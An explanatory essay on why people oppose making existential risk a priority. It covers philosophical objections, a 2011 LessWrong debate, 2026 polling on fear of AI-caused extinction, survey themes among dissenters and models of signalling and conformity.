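# Why people resist making existential risk a priority now

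## What does it mean to oppose working on existential risk now?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many people who would hate to see humanity end still oppose making these risks a priority now. Some think the danger is too remote, or doubt that anyone yet knows what would help. Supporters of the cause often suspect other motives, such as a wish to look sensible or a fear of the subject. A few supporters have also wondered whether they have missed something that the opponents know.

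The definition covers more than extinction because some futures with survivors would be about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) also points out that humanity will die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. Greaves therefore considers definitions that include any event roughly as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

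That involves a value judgement that philosophers dispute. On a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, extinction is enormously bad because it prevents so many future lives. The implications are less clear on a person-affecting view, which roughly counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody. Two people can both dread extinction because of the people it would kill, and still disagree by a huge factor about how much to spend on preventing it.

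### Timing, openness and rank

Prioritising existential risk now means openly using today's money, labour or policy to reduce it, ahead of other causes. Someone can reject the timing, the openness or the priority over other causes and still accept the other two.

A donor might agree that extinction is the worst thing that could happen and still leave her money in a fund until 2060, because she expects people to know better how to use it then. *Should we prioritize long term existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists alternatives to working on the risks of the next few years, including saving money for future generations to spend, reforming institutions, and improving decision-making in general. The writer thinks there is a three in four chance that effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, underrate reducing risk in the long term.

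Openness is harder to define, because the line between direct and indirect work on existential risk is blurry. In 2011, a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the future of AI, argued that education was a better investment than direct work, because humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how many intelligent and altruistic people there are. Another replied that education for that purpose is a way of addressing existential risk. A third noted that the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI risk, already seemed to spend almost all its money and volunteer time on education and outreach. Some distinction remains, because, as one participant observed, whom to educate may depend on what you want them to do afterwards.

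Forethought's *Against Maxipok* rejects only the claim that existential risk should come first. "Maxipok" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to improve humanity's long-term prospects should make reducing existential risk their overwhelming focus. The principle makes sense if nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best. *Against Maxipok* denies this. It argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed in the coming century, and that people can influence which ones do, so a civilisation that survives might still turn out much better or much worse. Someone who accepts this argument can still support explicit efforts to prevent extinction now, without putting them above everything else.

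The possible explanations for opposition do not fit all three claims equally well, so it helps to ask which claim a particular opponent rejects. Fear of ridicule could easily keep a person from working on extinction in public, but it is a poor explanation for refusing to donate privately. A manager whose own programme would lose money has a motive to contest the ranking, but may not mind the work going ahead if someone else funds it.

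### The exchange of February 2011

The argument about education came up under a LessWrong post of 27 February 2011 by a user who wrote as multifoliaterose. The author had gone back and forth on the subject for six months and was still undecided. The post offered reasons why a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by their effect on total welfare, might hold back from a direct focus on existential risk while fully accepting how much is at stake. There were four:

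- Many educated people hold that nobody can predict the future more than a few decades out, so the chance that any given model of future technology is correct may be far smaller than its users suppose.
- Estimates that multiply several guessed probabilities can come out much too high, a worry for which the author cited Anna Salamon's *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn’t) help*.
- Society may not be ready for a fringe cause, and backing one can wear its supporters down until they are no longer effective.
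- The size of the stake does not excuse a badly run charity, and to fund one anyway resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should govern how one lives.

The author's point about fringe causes draws on Roko's *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), another LessWrong post, which describes how friends, partners and children lose out when someone gives money and effort to strangers. Those few people notice the loss and have a reason to retaliate, while the billions who each gain a tiny amount do not notice. Roko supported this with studies of status and courtship that bear on it only loosely, and with personal experience, including the case of someone important in the existential risk movement whose partner wanted them to do less of that work. This experience is enough to show that such pressure exists, but not how common it is.

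One of the readers who objected argued that ordinary climate economics also looks ninety years ahead or more and relies on guesses about technology, growth and war, so this kind of uncertainty does not set existential risk apart. The same reader argued that, since everyone agrees a badly run charity is a bad buy, the choice that matters is between the best existential-risk project one can find and a charity that reduces the risk less but helps people alive now in conventional ways and displays more signs of virtue.

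In reply, multifoliaterose admitted to an intuition in favour of focusing on existential risk, but distrusted it for two reasons. The subject was hard to think about, because the information was poor and the considerations were many, and most of the author's acquaintances opposed a "near-term overt focus" on the cause. The author saw three possible explanations for their opposition: the author had implicit knowledge that the acquaintances lacked, the acquaintances had implicit knowledge that the author lacked, or they had motives unrelated to global welfare. The author leaned towards some mixture of the last two, and added, "I'm quite confused about this matter."

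This is thin evidence, because it is one person's impression of an unknown number of acquaintances, none of whom took part in the discussion. It is still a useful starting point, partly because a supporter took seriously the idea that the other side might know better. The list also conspicuously omits the possibility that the acquaintances had stated ordinary reasons and meant them.

Another commenter thought that real concern about saving the world should be rare among evolved creatures, because their ancestors hardly ever faced the problem and because it is always somebody else's problem too. To explain why anyone cared, the commenter suggested that people take up grand causes mainly as social signalling. This explains supporters much better than opponents, who on this view are just behaving as evolved creatures normally do. That could explain indifference, but a person who never thinks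 about human extinction has no need to argue against focusing on it, and multifoliaterose's acquaintances apparently had a view about it.

### Four explanations for one remark

*Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* describes its title as a retort that people who discuss existential risk often hear. For example, Ruth, a trustee of a health charity, might vote against a grant for research on pandemics that could end civilisation and tell the other trustees, "This is a distraction from the real issues."

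Ruth may mean what she says. Perhaps she has compared the grant with the charity's malaria programme and decided that preventing deaths that are certain to happen this year should come before reducing a danger whose probability nobody can estimate well. This is the stated-reasons explanation: people oppose the priority because of the reasons they give, such as doubts about probability, timing or tractability (whether effort would make any difference). It is a natural baseline because it assumes nothing about Ruth beyond what she has told the board. It is also a causal explanation. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is a good reason for it.

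Signalling means saying or doing something partly because of what it shows an audience about oneself. Suppose that most of Ruth's fellow trustees are doctors who regard talk of extinction as science fiction. When she calls the grant a distraction, she shows them that she is practical and one of them. She need not be lying, or even aware of the effect. The idea is weak because it can explain almost anything. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that in a rich society "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour goes back to some kind of signalling. If so, Ruth's remark is probably signalling, but so is the speech of the trustee who proposed the grant, and the figure doesn't explain why they disagree. A signalling explanation is useful here only if it names the audience and the quality that the remark displays to it.

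Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to hold, usually without noticing. Ruth might run the malaria programme, whose budget would pay for the grant. Or the thought of extinction might upset her, so that each flaw she finds in the proposal comes as a relief. She could reason like this even with no audience to impress. *AI risk and the rational voter* argues that the motive need not be strong, borrowing the economist Bryan Caplan's account of why voters hold false beliefs. One person's opinion about AI risk has almost no effect on what happens, so a mistaken opinion does that person almost no harm, and a little comfort or a modest shareholding can be enough to settle it. The paper argues by analogy, without data on what people think about AI. Its argument also fits Ruth less well than it fits most people, since a trustee's vote can decide a grant,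 even if it barely changes the odds of extinction.

Ruth may also have implicit knowledge, which guides a person's judgement correctly even though the person cannot fully put it into words. She has read grant proposals for twenty years, and this one reminds her of others that promised a great deal and came to nothing. She could not list the features she is reacting to, so she uses the closest phrase she has, "a distraction". A strong hunch that turns out wrong was never implicit knowledge, because the definition requires the judgement to be correct. Salamon's *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010), which multifoliaterose quoted in the 2011 exchange, recommends looking at track records. She argues that people whose justifications are incoherent may still be acting sensibly, but that one should not assume custom beats one's own model either.

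A listener will find this hard to detect. *Limits to legibility* describes judgements that come out of a mental "black box", with a presentable argument attached afterwards. Refuting the argument hardly changes the judgement. Ruth would behave this way if she had implicit knowledge, but also if she were protecting her budget. After one remark at one meeting, all four explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data, and several of them may be true of Ruth at once.

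### Explaining a belief and refuting it

If the other trustees discover that Ruth really was protecting her budget, that doesn't show she is wrong about the grant. To conclude that it does would be what logicians call the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she cannot win without it. The position may still be right, even though her reason for taking it is poor.

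Klement thinks the origin of a belief can be relevant to whether it is true. Knowing that a belief came from a reliable process, such as seeing a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight, is a good reason to think it true. Inferring from its origin that a belief is probably false is much harder, because one would have to show that the source is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces falsehoods much more often than truths. Such sources are rare. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but unreliable processes are usually just haphazard, like a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right half the time.

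The same point can be put as a ratio. What an observer learns from the bare fact of Ruth's opposition depends on

P(Ruth opposes the grant, if the grant is a mistake) ÷ P(Ruth opposes the grant, if it is not a mistake).

Suppose she would oppose the grant with probability 0.8 if it were a mistake and 0.4 if it were good. The ratio is 2, so an observer who started at even odds should move to two to one that the grant is a mistake. Now suppose her budget would make her oppose it with probability 0.9 in either case. The ratio is 1, and the observer should stay at even odds. Her opposition would be evidence in favour of the grant only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that she was more likely to oppose good grants than bad ones.

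If Ruth has implicit knowledge, the ratio is above 1 even if all her arguments are bad. If she is signalling or reasoning from a motive, the ratio may be close to 1, which would make her vote weak evidence about the grant. If she means what she says, the others can examine her reasons directly. More than one of these four explanations can be true. According to the abstract of *Debunking Debunking* (2023), someone can hold a belief because of factors that have nothing to do with its content and also have an independent justification for it. For example, Ruth may have read the proposal with suspicion because of her budget and then found a real flaw.

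Even setting aside an opponent's opinion as biased takes some evidence. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) argues that we need grounds for thinking that some factor tends to bias judgements on the question, that it applies to this person, and that nothing we know about her counteracts it. He rejects the argument that, because I am right and she is as able and well informed as I am, only bias can explain her mistake. That argument would let anyone dismiss everyone who disagrees. In an example he adapts, a father at a school music contest prefers his own son's performance. A stranger could reasonably discount the father's opinion until learning that he was a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Ballantyne concludes that people can reasonably discount their opponents less often than they might like.

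So knowing where Ruth's view comes from will rarely tell the board whether to make the grant, but it can help a supporter of the grant decide what to do next. If she means what she says, the supporter should answer her objection. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* offers some answers, for example that extinction would affect everybody while current harms affect fewer people, and that laws already exist for current harms but hardly any for threats on the scale of extinction. If Ruth's real doubt is about how probable extinction is, neither answer addresses it, and she needs better evidence about the probability.

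If she is guarding her programme, arguments will do little, but a promise that the malaria money is safe might do more. If she is speaking for the benefit of the doctors on the board, it may help to have a respected doctor propose the grant. Sometimes the advocates cause the resistance themselves. In an earlier post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose argued that people are quick to suspect anyone who seems to be claiming undeserved status, and that grand statements by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute therefore made his readers less likely to work on existential risk. The post reports no measurement of this effect. If the effect is real, advocates need to talk differently, because more argument in the same tone would make things worse.

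If Ruth's opposition rests on implicit knowledge, the supporter may be the one who has to give way. It would be useful to ask her which earlier proposals this one reminds her of and how those turned out. If most of them failed, the supporter should become less confident in the grant, even if Ruth never manages to say what is wrong with it. A supporter who misread her as merely self-interested would offer her incentives to drop a sound objection. That mistake could harm the charity much more than an afternoon spent arguing with someone who had already made up her mind, which is a practical reason to start with what opponents actually say.

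## Who opposes it, and what reasons do they give?

In the autumn of 2026, roughly a quarter of American adults told pollsters they were not worried about AI ending humanity. Many more were worried but still put other problems first. Nearly all the recent polling is American and about AI, so it is a poor guide to what people elsewhere think, or to what anyone thinks about nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

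### Levels of concern in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, covers how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The press rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. If the question used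 "could", the top answer is hard to interpret, because a person can be almost certain that something could happen and still expect that it won't.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want development to slow down but not stop.

Some people who are unconcerned about extinction still support regulating AI. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and only 9% were against. Since 25% were unconcerned about human survival, at least 11% of the sample must have been unconcerned but in favour of the standards. People have many other reasons to want rules for AI. In the same survey, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Support for regulating AI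 is therefore a bad measure of support for prioritising existential risk.

The best-known earlier result is from 2023, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed Americans a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and names pandemics and nuclear war as examples. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed in that survey. The 26% is close to Quinnipiac's 25%, but the two questions are too different to show whether opposition has changed in three years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a closer comparison, and reports that concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but has barely changed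 among conservatives.

Questions about worry also mix up how people feel with what they think will happen, as Rethink Priorities pointed out in the discussion under its report. When the organisation asked for probabilities instead, 13% of respondents gave extinction from AI no chance, about 30% put it between 0 and 4%, and the median answer was 15%. About twice as many people disagreed with the CAIS statement as gave extinction no chance, which suggests that many of those who disagreed accepted that there was some risk.

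### Concern and rank

People can agree that something is a priority without giving anything up for it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that let people rate several issues as important without choosing between them. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce, and most said the same about the environment and the economy.

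When people have to choose between issues, however, few prioritise AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. Most of the 6% must have had other concerns about AI, or thought extinction possible but not likely.

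The magazine's headline goes further than its data. Each voter could choose only two issues, so someone who chose the cost of living and healthcare may still care about AI. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that people rank AI low among public issues, even though the public broadly favours strong regulation of it, and that how high the public ranks an issue affects what policymakers do about it.

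One small study found the opposite ranking. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans which mattered more: money for reducing the risk of human extinction, or money for public services such as schools and health care. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint and 7 put extinction far ahead. These people had just answered other questions about human extinction, and the question named no particular danger or probability. The Argument's voters could choose from all political issues. Probably both results are right, and many people put extinction first only when asked about it.

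A public ranking of threats also measures something different from what supporters of the cause usually mean by priority. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* compares a poll with the list of pressing problems kept by the organisation, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. AI and catastrophic pandemics, the top two problems on that list, ranked below some other threats in the poll. The organisation was not surprised, because it gives extra weight to problems that get less attention than they deserve. Someone who thinks climate change is the greater danger could therefore still agree that the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere, but most polls don't include that question.

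Few people who leave AI out of their top two issues have argued against working on it, and perhaps few have even thought about it. People who read a claim about priority and rejected it provide better evidence of the reasons for opposition.

### What dissenters wrote

Rethink Priorities collected such evidence in a follow-up study of 1,101 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. It showed them the CAIS statement and asked whether they agreed with it and why. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes. A comment could count under several themes.

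| Theme | Share of dissenters | Typical comment, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36.0% | Climate change will finish us off much sooner |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | Governments turning AI on their own people are the real danger |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Siri cannot even take dictation reliably |
| Control | 8.8% | A computer does only what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace AI instead of fearing it |
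| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no emotions, so it has no reason to take over |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI could not do it without a body |

Some dissenters (7.9%) both mentioned other priorities and said that AI was not yet a threat. Counting these people only once, about half of the dissenters (49.7%) objected to the problem's rank, its timing, or both. They may well accept that the danger is real. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", but someone could say that and still think AI was quite bad.

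The wording of the statement probably encouraged this. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war, and many people answered by comparing AI with those two. Rethink Priorities suspects that some of them would support action on AI if nobody asked them to compare it with nuclear war. The 36% therefore partly reflects the statement's wording, and a different sentence might have produced a different list. But many respondents also brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention, so the wording cannot be the only cause.

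Younger dissenters were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%). The researchers had not predicted this and found it while checking for many possible differences, so they wanted a larger study to confirm it.

The comments about timing are the most puzzling, because many people went straight from "AI cannot do this now" to "we need not worry about it now". This follows only if AI will not become dangerous soon, or if there will be time to react once it does. Perhaps these respondents believed both and saw no need to say so in a short comment. They were also writing about the AI of 2023. One recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and remarked that 39 years later everyone was still here. Anyone whose real objection was that Siri worked badly ought to be having second thoughts by now, and it would be worth asking the same people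 again.

Some of the other reasons rest on factual mistakes. For example, developers train AI systems on data and often cannot predict their behaviour, so it is wrong to say that a system can do only what somebody explicitly programmed it to do. People can give mistaken reasons sincerely, and if these mistakes keep them opposed, correcting the mistakes should change some minds. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply.

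Rethink Priorities acknowledges the survey's main limitation, which is that people may not know why they hold a view and may make up a reason when asked. They may also have several reasons, in which case answering the one they wrote down would not change their minds. The low figure for science fiction, for example, is hard to interpret. Few people may dismiss the subject as silly, or those who do may prefer to write something that sounds more considered.

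The eight themes omit the objection that nothing useful can be done, although doubts about tractability are common among people who have thought about the subject for a long time. They also omit doubts about how much future generations matter. Many dissenters seem not to have considered that question, and there is experimental evidence that most people do not consider it unless someone raises it.

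### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills nearly everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because humanity could recover from near-extinction, while extinction would also take away everything that might have come afterwards.

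Schubert and colleagues turned this into an experiment, with 80% of people dying in the middle case. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% dead and 100% dead from best to worst. Those who gave the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted anyone who chose the last two as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the story. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, nobody died but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children. A third added to the original a short reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a terrible catastrophe. In a fourth, survivors would have a very long future that would be better than today in every conceivable way. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States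 and 196 Oxford students, who saw only two of the versions.

| Version of the story | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die (control) | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share finding extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.*

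So Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the immediate deaths, and by that measure losing 80% of humanity is most of the way to losing all of it. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras. The British results from the infertility version support it too, but in the United States the difference from the control group was small enough to be chance (p = 0.059).

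Only people who gave the expected ranking got the second question, and their share varied between versions, which might have distorted the results. Counting everyone in the British sample makes little difference. About 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the control group, compared with 39% in the reminder version and 67% in the wonderful-future version.

A more serious worry is that the reminder may have told people which answer the researchers wanted, because a sentence about humanity's long future just before a question about extinction is a strong hint. Even so, half of the British participants who read it, and about 60% of the Americans, chose the other answer, so the argument either did not convince them or did not convince them enough.

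This reveals a reason for opposition that people rarely state. In the American study of 183 people, a large majority thought extinction bad, and the average participant felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. But if extinction is only somewhat worse than a catastrophe that kills most people, existential risk has no special claim to priority and has to be weighed against malaria and ordinary pandemics by the number of deaths it would cause. Schubert and colleagues also tested people working to reduce existential risk, who consistently found extinction uniquely bad. Supporters and opponents can therefore disagree about how high a priority existential risk should be without either side having a hidden motive.

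### Longer versions of the objections

Philosophers and people who evaluate charities have worked out several of these objections in far more detail than a survey comment allows.

**Probability.** A low probability is not enough by itself to defeat the case for working on existential risk. A one in a thousand chance of losing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. It is more damaging to argue that nobody knows the probability well enough to multiply by it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a formal version of this argument in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). Suppose that projects typically do an amount of good *m* per dollar, with a spread (standard deviation) of *s*, and that someone estimates a new project's value at *e*, with a typical error of *t*. If both follow a bell curve, the sensible belief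 about the new project is

(m/s² + e/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²).

If *m* = 1 and *s* = 1, the formula adjusts an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 to about 1.001. A project that looked a thousand times better than normal now looks about normal, because the estimate is so uncertain that it should hardly count. An opponent who says "you just made that number up" is making the same point.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the value of projects follows a bell curve, which practically rules out in advance that any project could be a thousand times better than a typical one. If a few projects really are that good, the estimate deserves more weight than the argument gives it. The argument also works much better against a single speculative guess than against a risk supported by several independent kinds of evidence.

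**Tractability.** Someone can accept that the risk is high and still doubt that money would lower it. A malaria charity can count the illnesses it prevents, but people working on existential risk may go on for decades without finding out whether they are achieving anything, because nobody can count extinctions that did not happen. Some of the work could backfire, for example if research meant to defend against a pathogen showed someone how to make it. The objection is strong against a vague plan to influence the distant future, but weak against a proposal such as storing better protective equipment for hospital staff, which would also be useful in an ordinary pandemic.

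Some people say it is not yet time to work on existential risk, and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) supplies some of the reasoning missing from their comments. The main consideration in favour of waiting is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a risk is, the harder it is to foresee its form, and the more likely that work done today will prove irrelevant. Ord also gives reasons to start early. A field's direction is easier to change before it has settled, people who improve their skills early can use them for longer, and an hour spent recruiting others can produce many hours of work later. Building up the field and setting its direction should therefore come early, while much of the narrowly targeted work can wait until the danger is closer. This gives a donor a respectable reason to hold back from some projects, but not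 to ignore the subject until the danger arrives. The reason also weakens as a risk approaches, because there is less to gain by waiting to see it more clearly.

**Value.** The philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters often overestimate how much good a reduction in risk would do. The simplest model in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) assumes that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Getting through the present century is then worth *v/r*, which covers this century and all the later ones that humanity can expect to reach. Now suppose that a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of getting through by *fr*, so the gain is

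fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk, *r*, cancels out because a higher *r* means more danger to remove but also less future to save, as something else will probably destroy humanity before long. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of a single century. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical figures that supporters often use.

Many supporters reply that the risk may not stay constant. They believe that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. If the risk is *r* this century and a much smaller *q* in every later one, a project that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *frv/q*, where *v* is the value of one century. With a 20% risk now and a risk of one in ten thousand per century afterwards, removing a tenth of the present risk is worth 200 centuries. Under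 constant risk, the same project gains a tenth of one century. Someone's view of the cause may therefore change substantially depending on whether they expect the danger to pass. An opponent who expects dangerous technologies to keep coming has a coherent reason to think the cause overrated.

Thorstad makes a related point in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). He argues that calculations that multiply a tiny reduction in risk by a billion years of future lives make an assumption about future risk that looks modest but is very optimistic. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its risk of extinction down to about two in a million per century for ten million centuries.

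**Quality.** Forethought's *Against Maxipok* questions the priority of existential risk on different grounds, arguing that surviving futures may differ enormously in how good they are. In a made-up example, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a future with survivors would on average be 20% as good as the best one possible. Adding one percentage point to the chance of survival raises the expected value of the future by 0.2 points on a scale of 100. Adding one percentage point to the quality of the future raises it by 0.9. This favours work on values and institutions only if such work is not several times harder, and nobody has good figures for that. Success is at least easier to define for preventing a pandemic than for improving the values of the next thousand years.

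The case for waiting probably does not come from embarrassment or dislike of the subject, since Ord is one of the best-known supporters of work on existential risk. Arguments like these can clearly persuade people who have no wish to avoid the topic, but they may not be what persuades the average opponent. Of these arguments, only doubts about probability and timing come up often in the comments that Rethink Priorities collected, usually in a single sentence.

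### Does the subject distract from present harms?

Ruth, the trustee, called a grant for pandemic research "a distraction from the real issues", a reason that can be partly tested. People make the same objection about AI, claiming that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, looked for this effect in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, and then measured how much people worried about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

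That is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that concern about extinction uses it up. The experiments were large and preregistered, but they have the usual limits of survey research, since reading a few headlines is not much like following the news for years.

Critics of the focus on extinction can reply that the experiments tested the wrong thing, because their complaint is mainly about legislators, funders and newspapers, which have limited time, money and space. A voter can worry about both bias and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with one hearing a month can't use it to examine bias if it has spent it on extinction. Testing this complaint would mean following hearings, grants and news coverage over several years to see whether attention to present harms fell when attention to extinction rose. It might not fall, because some measures address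 both. For example, the independent safety standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported could cover biased systems as well as uncontrollable ones.

The reply is even stronger in Ruth's case, because her charity has one budget and a dollar spent on pandemic research can't be spent on mosquito nets. She is right if she means that the grant would take money from the malaria programme, and the board has to decide which use is better. But if she means that talking about civilisation-ending pandemics will make people stop caring about malaria, the results for AI give little support for that.

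## Is opposition a way of signalling to others?

Ruth may sincerely think the pandemic grant is a bad use of the charity's money and still care how her vote looks to the doctors on the board. If she would have voted differently in front of different people, signalling is part of the explanation. She might want the doctors to see her as sensible, warm-hearted or on their side. She might also resent the trustee who proposed the grant, because his concern for all humanity makes her own work look small. Psychologists have studied motives like these using trolley dilemmas, charities, vegetarians and gun laws. None of the experiments described below were about existential risk, so they apply to it only by analogy.

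### How a signal works

People signal traits that others care about but cannot see. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Molly Crockett explains that she can't observe another person's thoughts, so she infers how trustworthy they will be from their judgements. For Ruth, the trait might be practicality. The doctors want colleagues who spend money on things that work, and her vote is one of the few clues they get about whether she would.

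They have good reason to believe the clue only if an impractical person would find it harder to give. Suppose that a reputation for practicality is worth 3 to any trustee. Voting against the grant costs a practical trustee 1, because she never liked it much. It costs a dreamer 5, because he would be voting down the project he cares about most. The practical trustee comes out 2 ahead by opposing the grant, while the dreamer would end up 2 behind, so he supports it. The doctors can then tell them apart. In general, a signal separates the two kinds of people when

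cost to those who have the trait < value of being believed < cost to those who lack it.

If the dreamer lost only 2 instead of 5 by voting against the grant, he would vote against it too, and the doctors would learn nothing from anyone's vote. A remark over dinner is closer to this second case, because almost anyone can call existential risk a distraction and lose little by it. Such remarks still carry some information if most people dislike misrepresenting their views or worry about getting caught.

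A vote cast as a signal can also be evidence about the grant. If practical people are better than dreamers at spotting bad grants, and only practical people vote against this one, then their votes are some evidence that it is bad, even if they voted partly to impress the doctors.

Signalling explains opposition only if people expect others to draw conclusions from what they say, and change what they say because of it. This is harder to show than that others draw such conclusions. Moss et al. (2025), in *Signaling intolerance*, studied whether people treat moral claims as objectively true or as relative. The position a person took strongly affected what others thought of them. Participants also gave different answers when asked to respond in whatever way would please a particular judge, so they knew how to make a good impression. But when the researchers told them only that someone who agreed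 or disagreed with them would be evaluating them, their answers did not change. Perhaps the participants didn't care about a stranger's opinion, or perhaps concern for reputation affects what people say less than others' reactions would suggest.

### Looking sensible

Human extinction is a common subject of films, so a person who brings it up at a budget meeting may seem gullible or a little strange. Arguing against making it a priority, or changing the subject, is a safe way to look sensible and normal.

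Most of the evidence for this is about conformity in general. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others unanimously give an obviously wrong answer, and went along with the group about a third of the time. In *Effective altruism and the human mind*, Schubert and Caviola argue that the same bias makes it hard for new ideas about doing good to get a hearing, because people are sceptical of them and stick to their old ways. But conformity would hold back any unfamiliar cause, so it doesn't explain why existential risk in particular should meet resistance once people have heard of it.

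People can also be wrong about what their audience thinks. Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which many people privately hold a view but each believes that most others do not. Suppose that Tom, a civil servant, privately thinks his department should do more about engineered pathogens. Saying so to a colleague is worth 2 to him, and costs him 5 if the colleague disapproves. His expected cost is

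chance that the colleague disapproves × 5.

If Tom thinks that 60% of his colleagues would disapprove, his expected loss from speaking is 3, which is more than the gain of 2, so he stays silent. If the true figure is 20%, the expected loss is 1, and he would speak if he knew. The break-even point is 40%. When everyone in the department makes the same mistake, nobody mentions the idea, even though four out of five people have no objection to it. Each person then takes the others' silence as confirmation that most of them would disapprove.

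So far this explains why people keep quiet, but not why they actively oppose the cause. Suppose Tom can also make a joke about people who worry about the apocalypse. The joke gains him 2 with a colleague who disapproves of the cause and loses him 2 with one who does not. If he thinks 60% disapprove, he expects to gain 0.4 (1.2 minus 0.8), and he may well make the joke if he doesn't much mind being insincere. If he knew the true figure was 20%, he would expect to lose 1.2. A mistaken belief about the audience can therefore turn a private supporter into a public critic, and the joke will make the next person overestimate disapproval even more.

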